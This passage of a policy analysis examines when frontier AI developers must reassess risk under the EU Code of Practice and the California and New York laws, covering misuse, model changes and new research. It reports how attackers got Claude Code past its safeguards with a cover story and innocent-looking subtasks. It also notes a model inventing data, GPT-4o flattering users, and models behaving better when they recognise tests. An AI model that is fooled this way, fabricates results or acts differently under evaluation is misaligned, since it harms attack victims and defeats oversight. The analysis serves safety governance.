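Pressure to widen the definition is growing. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues on implementing the law, concludes that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November, state officials recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Expanded reporting would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, but would not by itself have required OpenAI to reassess any risks. The officials also recommended requiring independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. If the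 legislature adopted this recommendation, a developer might have to keep testing a released model even if no incident had occurred.

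## Whether detected misuse requires a reassessment

Through filters and account investigations, developers often discover misuse before it causes any harm they would have to report as an incident. A misuse observation (evidence that someone has used or tried to use a model to do harm) does not by itself require a reassessment under any of the three sets of rules. The EU Code requires a full reassessment if the observation materially undermines the signatory's reasons for accepting the model's risks. California and New York require one only if the developer has promised it in its framework.

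### What developers find

Misuse is common. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that it later studied, about two a day, for breaking its usage policy's rules on cyberattacks. This count covers only one company and one kind of harm.

The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The attackers told the model that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. The model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved the main steps.

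Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and improved its filters for cyber misuse. It does not mention a new risk assessment in its account of the response.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, highlighted a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic chose the report's cases because they were notable and new, and said they "aren't typical misuse", according to WDBO, a Florida radio station.

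Companies differ in how much misuse they disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, listed eight OpenAI reports on malicious use between February 2024 and October 2025. It listed two from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, but none from Meta or xAI about frontier models. The difference probably reflects publishing habits more than which models criminals use.

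### How misuse can meet the EU test

Misuse can fall under four of the examples Measure 7.6 gives of grounds for updating a Model Report, although none of them mentions it and the list is not exhaustive.

The broadest example covers developments that undermine the earlier tests as a guide to real-world behaviour, or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate. Misuse that gets past a safeguard is often good evidence of this. In the 2025 espionage campaign, each task looked legitimate in isolation, so a test of single requests would have overestimated how reliably the model refused to help with attacks. A signatory whose justification relied on such a test would have reasonable grounds to doubt that justification. A single failure is weaker evidence if the company had already allowed for some, for example by assuming that its filter would miss 1% of harmful requests.

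A material change in the model's use also counts. The Code's glossary (Samwald and colleagues) defines use as use by "the Signatory or other actors", with no exception for criminals. A Model Report must describe how people have used the model and how the signatory expects them to use it, and explain the signatory's assumptions about use. If the signatory wrote in the report that it expected amateurs to ask for help with simple malware, and investigators then find a state agency using the model to run automated intrusions, the use has changed materially. But almost any misuse would fit a prediction as loose as "some users will attempt misuse". Misuse that began on the day of release and went unnoticed is not a change either, although it would suggest that the original assessment was inaccurate.

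Detected misuse most clearly requires a reassessment when it meets a condition that the company wrote into its own Model Report, such as "our justification fails if more than five accounts a month get past the biological filter". The Code does not specifically require a condition about misuse, but the company must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, and any company with a popular model can foresee that people will attack its safeguards. A Model Report that relies on a filter but has no condition about the filter failing is therefore arguably incomplete.

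Misuse can also count as a near miss. The argument for treating it as one is strong when only luck prevented the harm, for instance if a man obtains working instructions for a weapon and the police arrest him the next day for an unrelated offence. The argument is weak if a safeguard stopped him at the first request, because every request blocked by a working filter would then count as a near miss.

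If misuse doesn't meet any of these grounds, the signatory must still consider it in its continuous assessment under Measure 1.2. A sensible response would be to repeat an automated test using the attackers' methods, and to start the full process if the model does badly.

### Monitoring for breaches of use restrictions

Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, lists eleven example methods, none of them compulsory. One is "collecting relevant information about breaches of the model's use restrictions" and about any incidents that follow from those breaches.

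*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission, objected that the draft required providers to monitor how their models were deployed, either to detect breaches of use restrictions or as part of their own products, and asked for more flexibility. The final Code requires signatories to monitor models in their own products but makes collecting information on breaches optional. The submission also proposed removing near misses from incident reporting, and the final Code requires reporting them only where they form part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. Industry therefore got much of what it wanted on both points, though the submission may not have caused the changes.

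A record of breaches is weak grounds for a reassessment by itself. It shows that users broke the rules, but the signatory's justification concerns how much harm the model could do, and the users behind a thousand banned accounts might all have failed to get anything useful. It matters more how many users succeeded, which safeguard they got around, and whether they had more skill or money than the signatory had assumed.

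But a signatory that collects these records cannot leave them only with its enforcement team, because a pattern of breaches could undermine the Model Report or reveal a systemic risk that the first assessment left out.

### Misuse under the state laws

In California and New York, the only duty that misuse triggers under the statutes is to report it, and only if it amounts to a critical safety incident. Most misuse by ordinary users could qualify only as harm from a catastrophic risk, because the other kinds of incident concern access to a model's weights or the model's own behaviour. To qualify as such harm, the misuse would probably have to cause a disaster.

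California's legislature did consider misuse. One of SB 53's opening findings, in the copy on AGORA, refers to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", including hacking and biological attacks. The New York State Senate text copies most of that sentence but leaves out these words. Findings do not create duties, but a California regulator, unlike one in New York, could cite these words to support a broader reading of the incident definition.

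The narrow definition of an incident may also affect what companies look for. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to set up monitoring for unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, and model behaviour that attempts to get around safeguards. This is sensible advice on complying with the RAISE Act, and it follows the incident definition closely, but it does not mention users who get around the safeguards. A developer that built its monitoring only to satisfy the state laws could overlook most misuse without breaching either.

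For any misuse short of a critical safety incident, the developer's duties depend on its framework. If the developer has promised there to reassess a model whenever its risk changes materially, that promise would cover some misuse even if the framework does not mention misuse.

### The wording that New York repealed

New York's legislature had originally passed a much broader definition. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill it approved in June 2025, required developers to disclose any "safety incident". The term covered known cases of critical harm, and also four kinds of event that could happen before anyone was hurt:

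- a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request;
- theft, "malicious use", accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- the critical failure of any technical or administrative control;
- "unauthorized use" of a frontier model.

Such an event counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention.

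For example, a thief might use a stolen company account to get substantial help with a pathogen. This would have been unauthorised use, and probably evidence of increased risk. The developer would have had 72 hours to inform the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, even if the police had already caught the thief. Under the current law, the developer must report this only if the thief causes harm.

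The bill did not define "unauthorized". The word clearly covered a person with no right to use the account, and perhaps a paying customer who broke the terms of use. "Malicious use" applied to the weights, so it fit someone who holds a copy of the model better than someone who types requests into a chatbot.

The bill required developers to disclose safety incidents, but not to reassess risk after them. However, it also prohibited developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it defined deployment to include making the model available to others. A developer that reported evidence of increased risk and kept selling the model without checking whether the risk was still reasonable would therefore have been in a weak legal position. It could have argued that it deployed the model only once, months earlier, when the risk seemed reasonable, but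 most legal departments would probably still have wanted a new assessment on file.

The 2026 amendment removed the definition and the prohibition. The governor gave general reasons. In the passage of her approval message quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she criticises the bill's lack of specificity and describes the agreed changes as clarifications, including standardised criteria for frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. She does not explain there why unauthorised use should no longer count.

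The negotiations suggest that nobody had to decide that question separately. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with text almost identical to SB 53. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report an incident on reasonable belief, but not the provisions on misuse. New York lawyers Berman and Oberfield say industry leaders softened the language so that "only more egregious acts" were reportable.

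It is fair to call "unauthorized use" too unspecific, because it could cover two colleagues sharing a password. That criticism is less convincing when applied to the condition that the event must show an increased risk, since the current law still requires developers to judge whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which is about as difficult. The drafters could have kept "unauthorized use" and defined it more precisely.

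### Whether misuse should be an express trigger

The main argument for naming misuse as a trigger is that misuse can give early warning of weak safeguards. After a model is released, thousands of people with different skills and motives try their own attacks, and some find weaknesses that testers missed because they could try only the attacks they thought of. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign combined a cover story with a long series of innocent-looking tasks, and their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. A developer that learns of such a method can test its other safeguards against it before someone uses it to do more damage.

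Misuse can also show that an assessment is out of date even when no single case is serious. Anthropic studied 832 banned accounts and concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk attackers from high-risk ones. They now differ in orchestration, meaning how well they coordinate the AI's work. An assessment that treated unskilled users as a minor danger would need revising, even if none of those accounts had caused a reportable incident. An express trigger for reassessment would give investigators a clear reason to pass such findings to the staff who assess risk.

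The most obvious objection to requiring a full reassessment after every detected misuse is the volume. If a company banned two accounts a day and each ban required a reassessment, about 60 more would be waiting by the time it finished the first month-long test. Much of that work would be wasted, because many banned users never get anything dangerous. The industry submission on the Code's third draft made a similar case against reporting near misses. It called their scope unclear and argued that companies should use their limited resources to report and respond to confirmed incidents.

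A trigger based on detection could also discourage developers from looking for misuse, since a company with a larger investigations team would find more and have to do more reassessments. Companies that now publish detailed case studies might publish less, because each one could become evidence that a reassessment was due. The trigger would also affect developers unequally, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can see what users ask, but one that lets people download the weights mostly cannot.

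The objections about volume and noise justify a high threshold, but not leaving misuse out altogether. New York's repealed condition, which required demonstrable evidence of increased risk, would have excluded most of the 832 accounts. A rule could also apply to patterns of misuse instead of individual accounts, and require only a short written decision on whether a pattern contradicts the current assessment. The company would run a full reassessment only if the pattern did contradict it.

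The disincentive to look for misuse is harder to fix, because a higher threshold does not remove it. Fixing it requires a separate duty to monitor. The EU Code already has one, although signatories have a lot of freedom in how they carry it out. California and New York impose no general duty to monitor for misuse, so if California only added a misuse trigger to SB 53, a developer could avoid the trigger by monitoring less.

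### Six cases

The cases below assume a large developer that has signed the EU Code and has a model above both compute thresholds. Neither state statute would require a reassessment in any of these cases, so the state analysis covers whether the event would be a critical safety incident.

**A largely automated espionage campaign.** If a signatory discovered the 2025 campaign today, it would clearly have to do a full reassessment under the EU Code. Large-scale cyberattacks are among the four risks that every signatory must assess, some of the intrusions succeeded, and the attackers used a simple cover story to get around the model's training to avoid harm. Anthropic could argue that it had expected this, because it had already found in its evaluations that cyber capabilities were doubling in six months. But it also wrote that what stood out was how quickly attackers had used such capabilities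 at scale, and it called the operation a fundamental shift, which suggests that its earlier assumptions about use needed updating.

Under the state laws, it matters whether human oversight of the attack was "meaningful", and Anthropic's report contains evidence on both sides. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials, and the final selection of data to take. In one example, however, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At its busiest, the model carried out several operations a second, too many for anyone to follow. A regulator could reasonably conclude that such brief approvals were not meaningful oversight.

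The oversight was probably still meaningful. The definition requires the absence of meaningful "oversight, intervention, or supervision", so any one of these would take the attack outside it. The operators made decisions at the points where the attack became more serious, and could have stopped it at each one. They also had to check the results carefully because the model exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data. Even a quick review can be important, as when a commander authorises a raid in seconds.

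A regulator might instead consider each part of the campaign separately. After one approval, the model tested stolen credentials across a victim's internal systems by itself, which could be a cyberattack in its own right. Even then, Anthropic reported no deaths and no damage near $1 billion, so the campaign would be a critical safety incident only if a much smaller harm can count as a catastrophic risk materialising. New York's repealed wording would have avoided both difficulties, because it required only evidence that the risk of a larger, unsupervised attack had increased.

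**The 2026 espionage campaign.** The Russian-aligned campaign is a harder case under the EU Code because signatories already knew that state-backed groups could use AI agents in this way. If a signatory had updated its assessment after the 2025 campaign, a similar campaign might confirm the new assessment instead of undermining it, unless it revealed something new. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's September report found that AI had removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. A justification that assumed only well-funded groups could run such campaigns would therefore no longer hold.

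WDBO also reports that Anthropic blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and has added stronger safeguards to its latest models. If a signatory blocks such research and adds safeguards only to its latest models while still selling older ones, the AI Office could reasonably ask why the signatory still considers the older models' risks acceptable.

If a user asks for help with a biological weapon and the filter blocks the request, that by itself does not require a reassessment under the EU Code, because the safeguard worked as the signatory expected. A reassessment could be required if such requests became ten times as common as the signatory had assumed, or if the filter blocked only the user's fifth attempt after the model had answered parts of the first four. Under California's and New York's laws, the blocked request is not a critical safety incident because it caused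 no harm. New York's repealed text would not have covered an ordinary refusal either, because a refusal is not evidence of increased risk.

If criminals used a model to run 50,000 personalised scams that took €2,000 each, the losses would total €100 million. The state definition of catastrophic risk would exclude them because they would not come from a single incident. The EU Code does not list fraud separately among its four specified risks, but one of those risks, harmful manipulation, includes distorting the behaviour of large populations through deception or personalised targeting. That could well describe these scams.

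The signatory could reply that systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and that criminals could have written the same messages with an older one. This would be a good answer for simple scam emails, but a much weaker one if the model had held long, convincing conversations with each victim. New York's repealed definition of critical harm had no single-incident rule, so the frauds might have counted as evidence of increased risk if the model had run them without meaningful human intervention.

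If researchers publish a way around a model's safeguards, the EU Code clearly requires a reassessment when the signatory confirms that the bypass works on dangerous requests and the signatory's justification relied on those safeguards. This holds even if nobody is known to have misused the bypass. A weakness that nobody has exploited can therefore be a stronger trigger than an attempt at misuse that the safeguards stopped, because the Code's test depends on whether the safeguards are as good as the signatory claimed.

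Under California's and New York's current laws, the bypass is not a critical safety incident because it has caused no harm. Under the repealed text of New York's law, it might have counted as a critical failure of a technical control if it showed an increased risk of critical harm.

**Misuse of a competitor's similar model.** Measure 7.6 covers incidents and near misses involving similar models, but its example about changes in use refers only to the signatory's own model. Misuse of a competitor's model is therefore most clearly grounds for reassessment if it caused or nearly caused a serious incident. Such misuse can also suggest that the signatory's own assessment is inaccurate. Anthropic wrote that the 2025 campaign probably reflected patterns across frontier models, so other developers had good reason to test their own models with the same cover story.

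The Code's definition of a similar model compares capabilities, propensities and affordances, but does not mention safeguards. A signatory therefore cannot dismiss the incident by arguing that a better filter makes its model dissimilar. It can still argue that its justification holds because the filter would have stopped the attack, preferably after testing this. It may know more about the attack than the public does. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Neither state law covers misuse of another company's model.

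In the table, only the EU column concerns a reassessment. The other two concern a report to the state.

| Case | EU Code: full reassessment | California and New York: critical safety incident | New York's repealed text: safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largely automated espionage campaign, 2025 | Clear | Arguable, but weak: people approved the main steps, and the reported harm was too small | Arguable, with a strong case for increased risk |
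| Espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, 2026 | Arguable: depends on whether it revealed anything the assessment had not allowed for | Arguable at best: depends on human supervision and the size of the harm | Arguable |
| Blocked request for weapons help | No, unless it forms part of an unexpected pattern or the safeguard nearly failed | No | No |
| Many small frauds | Arguable: may be harmful manipulation | No | Arguable, if the model acted without meaningful human intervention |
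| Published bypass with no known harm | Clear, if it works on dangerous requests and the justification relied on the safeguard | No | Arguable, as the critical failure of a control |
| Misuse of a competitor's similar model | Arguable: stronger after an incident or near miss | No | No |

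## Changes to a model that require a new assessment

Developers usually keep changing a model after its release by training it further, connecting it to new tools, letting it work longer on each question or bringing out cheaper versions. Any of these changes can make the model more dangerous than the one they assessed. Under the EU Code, a signatory's duty to reassess depends on whether the change is material. In California and New York, a developer must publish a new transparency report if it deploys a "substantially modified version" of the model.

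### Material change under the EU Code

Under Measure 7.6, a material change in a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances is one ground for updating its Model Report. Samwald and colleagues give three examples: further post-training (training that follows the initial run), access to additional tools, and more inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it answers). Of these, only post-training changes the model's weights, so a signatory may have to reassess a model even if its weights haven't changed since launch.

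Signatories that deliberately change a model must complete any full process and updated report the change requires before they put the changed model on the market. For a material upgrade, this usually means about a month of testing before release. A signatory acting in good faith may send the AI Office the updated report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay, but it must still finish the assessment before release.

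A signatory can avoid some of this delay by testing planned changes in advance. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluations to match the model's expected use, including integrations the signatory plans to add. If a company tested its model with a web browser before launch and connects the browser three months later, its original justification may already cover the change.

The rule also lets a company release a minor update, such as retraining that improves the model's Finnish, at once if the update does not affect the reasons for accepting the model's risks. The company makes that judgment itself, usually from lighter automated tests, so those tests largely determine which updates get a full assessment.

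### One model with many versions

Under the Code's glossary, "model" in risk assessment generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A company therefore cannot assess only its well-protected chatbot and ignore an unprotected version that it offers to selected customers.

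The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) similarly treat a model's development as a single lifecycle. It begins with the large pre-training run, the initial training on a huge amount of data, and includes whatever the provider later does to develop the model. Examples include distillation, merging the weights of several models, and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory).

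Giving an updated model a new name therefore does not change the developer's duties. If "version 4.5" comes from the same pre-training run as version 4, the developer needs a full assessment before release only when the changes are material. If it comes from a new run, the developer must complete the full process, even if the improvement is small.

An assessment can also be out of date on the day of release if the developer keeps training the model after testing it. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI ran their final safety evaluations for biological and chemical risk on the released versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. It did not note this for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Meta's Llama 4, so readers cannot tell whether Google and Meta tested the versions they released.

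### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

Neither state defines "substantially modified". Large developers describe their own methods for deciding this in their frameworks, but the phrase is better read as having a meaning independent of those methods. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a report for a substantially modified version, and they have no framework in which to define the term. A court could therefore find that a modification was substantial even if the developer's method had classified it as minor.

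It is less clear whether a change made without training counts as modifying the model. In the text on AGORA, SB 53 lists "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" in its rule for counting training compute, which suggests that modifications are changes to the weights. The definition of "deploy" also describes combining a model with other software as something a third party does with the model, which implies that the software is separate. On this reading, adding a tool or weakening a filter does not modify the model.

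The narrower reading, that a model is only its weights, fits the text better, and a developer could reasonably rely on it until a court or regulator says otherwise. A state could still argue that both laws are meant to inform the public about catastrophic risk, and that a tool can raise this risk more than a round of fine-tuning does. SB 53 also defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough to include more than the weights.

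OpenAI's California framework has no explicit test for a substantial modification and offers only optional, lighter evaluations for updated models. This seems to fall short of what SB 53 requires, although OpenAI could point to its separate *Preparedness Framework*. As METR quotes it, that policy covers "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys a model, if they make an existing report on its capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". This test is workable and does not depend on whether the weights have changed.

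Anthropic's proposal for transparency rules uses almost the same phrase as the states. It would have developers update their documents "if models are substantially modified". The phrase is flexible enough to suit new training methods, but two companies could make the same change and only one of them would publish a report.

### Similarly safe or safer models

The EU Code requires less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. For any risk where the model qualifies, the signatory need not involve outside evaluators before or after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the Code no longer requires the six-monthly updates.

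A safe reference model must meet three conditions:

- It has passed the full process and the AI Office has its Model Report, or it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025.
- The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

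The signatory then compares the new model with the reference model. It must foresee no way for the new model to cause the harm that differs materially from those already identified for the reference model. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible errors and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that could be expected to raise the risk materially. The signatory must leave a safety margin wide enough to account for gaps in its knowledge.

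This is a sensible way to save effort on small models. The exception for older models is harder to defend, because a model released in early 2025 can serve as a reference without having passed the Code's full process. That exception matters less each year, as few developers will want to release a model no more capable than one from early 2025.

Suppose a company releases a small model in January, with its larger model as the reference. In March, researchers show that the larger model can give working help with pathogens, which the company's tests had missed. The larger model no longer qualifies as a reference, and the company has until September to find another one or do all the work it skipped on the small model.

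The six-month period applies only to replacing the reference or completing the skipped work. If the March finding also gives the company reasonable grounds to doubt its justification for the small model, the usual duties to update the report and reduce unacceptable risks apply without the six-month wait.

### When another company modifies the model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

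For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. If the business does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for any model with systemic risk. A business without the original figure can therefore become a provider using less compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional, and the guidelines note that few modifications may currently meet the criterion.

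A business that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. The Commission's reason is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee at least some of the effects of smaller modifications.

The one-third criterion determines who is responsible for a modified model, not whether an existing assessment is still reliable. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that the criterion applies only to downstream companies. A developer could not justify skipping a reassessment of its own model by saying it used only 5% more compute. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can take far less compute than that, and switching off a filter takes no training.

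If a software company uses little compute to fine-tune a model and remove its safeguards, the company does not become a provider under the compute criterion. The original developer may still have to reassess its model, because people are now using it in a way the developer had assumed the safeguards would prevent. If the company fine-tunes the model through the developer's own online service, the guidelines suggest that control of the weights may help determine who made the modification, so the developer may be responsible for it from the start.

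### Six changes under both tests

The table assumes a large developer that has signed the Code and has a model above both compute thresholds.

| Change | EU Code: full process before release | California and New York: new transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune released under the old name | Yes, if it materially undermines the justification | Yes, if the modification is substantial |
| Tool connection added months later | Yes, if material and the original assessment did not cover it | Probably not |
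| Larger reasoning budget | Yes, if material and the original tests used a smaller one | Probably not |
| Weakened safety filter | Yes, if the justification relied on the filter | Probably not |
| Cheaper distilled version | Yes if material, but with less testing if it is similarly safe or safer | Only if it is itself a frontier model, or a substantially modified version of one |
| Model used only inside the company | Usually no, because nothing goes on the market | No |

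In April 2025, OpenAI released a fine-tuned update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and found that the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later explained that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its pre-release tests had not been broad or deep enough to catch the behaviour.

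A tendency to flatter is a propensity, so a similar update today could be a material change under the Code, particularly if the signatory's case on harmful manipulation relied on the model's honesty. But a signatory whose tests showed nothing unusual would probably have had no grounds to run the full process before release, and its duty to do so would begin when complaints arrived. The Code can therefore require testing before a change that the developer expects to be material, but it offers less protection when a change has effects the developer did not expect.

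If the developer connects its model to a laboratory-ordering service, it is deliberately changing the model's affordances and must finish any necessary reassessment before making the connection. If a customer makes the connection, the developer has made no deliberate change. It may still have to update its report because the model's integrations have changed, but it can do so afterwards.

A larger reasoning budget, such as an hour of work instead of a minute, can help a model solve problems it previously failed. The Code specifically mentions inference compute, so a signatory cannot dismiss the change just because the weights are the same. The state laws are weakest here, because a developer could offer a much more capable service without modifying the model itself.

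The EU Code's list of material changes does not name safeguards such as filters, but its general test clearly covers changes to them. The Code's glossary treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model. Under the California and New York laws, weakening a filter may not count as modifying the model, because the filter is often separate software. The developer could still breach its own framework if it promised in that framework to keep the filter in place.

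**A distilled version** usually knows less than the original model, but it may not keep all of the original's safety training, and a low price can bring many more users. A signatory to the EU Code should therefore check the safeguards as well as the benchmark scores. Under both state laws, a new small model trained on the larger one's answers is probably a frontier model only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations. If the developer instead cuts down the larger model directly, SB 53 counts the original training too.

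**A model used only inside the company.** A signatory must assess systemic risks throughout development, but it must finish the full assessment process beforehand only for changes it puts on the market. The guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if the company uses the model for processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Using a model to decide which customers to suspend would probably count, while using one only to suggest research ideas probably would not.

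In California and New York, using a model only internally does not count as deployment, so it does not require a transparency report. A large developer must still send the state its summaries of internal risk assessments.

### Updated models with little new documentation

Developers have sometimes published a short addendum for an updated model, or no safety document at all. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it published an addendum to the Claude Opus 4 system card. Its safety policy at the time required a comprehensive assessment only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed that way. Anthropic explained that Opus 4.1 did not meet this standard, but ran a range of tests anyway. This is a good example to follow for small updates, because readers could see both the standard and the reason for the shorter document.

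OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. That may have been reasonable, since OpenAI already had more capable models. But "frontier" had no legal definition in this context, and outsiders could not check the claim without the results a card would have contained.

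Both releases came before SB 53 took effect. Under that law, OpenAI's explanation would be sufficient if GPT-4.1 had used less than 10^26 operations, however much it differed from earlier models. Under the EU Code, the explanation would be sufficient only if GPT-4.1 was not a model with systemic risk. If it was, OpenAI would have to show either that the update was not material or that it had done the assessment.

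A longer document can also leave questions open. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had published a safety report for the model and maintained that it was complying with the law. It said a statement in the report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its *Preparedness Framework*. Officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute shows that a company and its critics may not notice an ambiguity in a framework until a new model reaches the situation that the framework describes.

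### Many small changes

If a developer updates its model every few weeks and compares each version only with the previous one, it may never find a change large enough to count as material or substantial. After a year, though, the model could be far more capable than the one the developer assessed.

Developers can account for the combined effect of small updates by comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes did this. It required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better methods. If each update raised effective compute by half, the totals after four successive updates would be 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 times the level of the last assessed version. The fourth update would therefore require an assessment, even though no single update came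 close to a fourfold increase.

Under the same policy, six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements was also enough to require a new assessment. Anthropic used calendar time because it could not measure the effect of those improvements more precisely. This method is crude, but it catches gains that a compute figure misses. Anthropic replaced this version of the policy in February 2026.

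Other companies handle accumulated changes in different ways. Microsoft's policy, according to METR, promised a screening test at least every six months to detect gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Amazon promised to re-evaluate deployed models before "any major updates", which would not by itself cover a series of minor ones. Google DeepMind promised a further assessment when a later version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better, but only until it retired the model or deployed a more capable one, even though attackers can keep using an older model after that.

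The EU Code's wording favours comparing a changed model with the model as last assessed. Measure 7.6 concerns the justification in the current Model Report, and that justification describes the model as the signatory last assessed it. The rule on reference models supports this reading, because a model that skipped parts of the full process has arguably not completed it and so should not become the reference for the next model. Without this limit, a company could disregard a "minor" increase at every step and end up with a model very different from any it had properly tested.

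OpenAI's framework is looser than the Code about when a developer can skip a six-monthly update. The Code allows this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed", while OpenAI's framework requires only that its capabilities "have not materially changed". A model with new tools and six months of minor training could therefore be exempt under OpenAI's framework but not under the Code, even though the six-monthly update should cover such a model.

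California and New York have no rule on which earlier version a modified model should be compared with. A "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" could mean one that differs substantially from last week's version. A regulator could argue that the comparison should be with the model in the latest transparency report, since the public has no information about the versions in between. That argument is persuasive, but a developer could specify the comparison in one sentence of its framework, and either state could require it to.

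Even with a fixed baseline, a company needs regular measurements. METR's template suggests lighter tests during development after each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before a model gets new tools. A company could run similar tests on every update after release and compare the results with those from the last full assessment. Automated tests take little enough effort to run this often, and the company would need to repeat the month-long full assessment only when the total change was large.

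Benchmarks will miss some of the drift. If a model already answered 97% of the questions correctly when the developer assessed it, the score has almost no room to rise, so the developer needs harder tests and must run them on the old version as well. A single score also doesn't measure changes to the filter, the tools and the customer base. A developer should keep a running list of every change since the last full assessment. Before each release, it should check the whole list against its reasons for accepting the risk.

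## New research and a changing state of the art as triggers

A developer can discover that its risk assessment was wrong even if the model hasn't changed. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported in August that Anthropic had disclosed the lapse and raised its February risk rating. The lapse lasted eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and the revised rating was still no higher than "low". Anthropic revised the rating because of what it had learned about its safeguards, not because a model had changed.

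The fifth ground in Measure 7.6 covers discoveries like this one. In Samwald and colleagues' wording, it has three parts: the "external validity" of earlier tests, better evaluation methods, and "other reasons" to think an assessment materially inaccurate. The table matches each part to a kind of news, with invented examples.

| News | Example | Part of the fifth ground | What to redo first |
|---|---|---|---|
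| A better way of drawing out capabilities | A new prompting method raises a model's score on laboratory questions from 40% to 60% | Better evaluation methods | Capability tests |
| A finding that the tests did not predict real behaviour | A model refuses dangerous requests when it recognises a test, but answers real users | External validity | Safeguard tests, in a more realistic setting |
| A change in the world | A cheaper way to make a toxin removes the step at which most amateurs failed | "Other reasons" | The estimate of harm, perhaps with no new tests |

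### Better tests and misleading tests

A test score measures only what the testers managed to get the model to do. If researchers find a better way to prompt the model or connect it to tools, it can score much higher, and once the method is public, attackers can use it too. The Code's glossary calls the work of drawing out a model's abilities "model elicitation". Its aim is to measure the full range of what people can probably get a model to do.

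The fifth ground refers to better methods, not higher scores, so it can apply before anyone has tried the new method on the signatory's own model. The obvious first step is to give the method a quick trial on that model. If the score barely changes, the signatory has a good reason to leave its justification as it is.

An evaluation has external validity if its results predict well how the model behaves outside the test. Evaluation awareness threatens this, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. A finding that it is more common can weaken an assessment more than a better prompting method does, because it casts doubt on every test the company ran in the same setting, including results it had planned to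 reuse.

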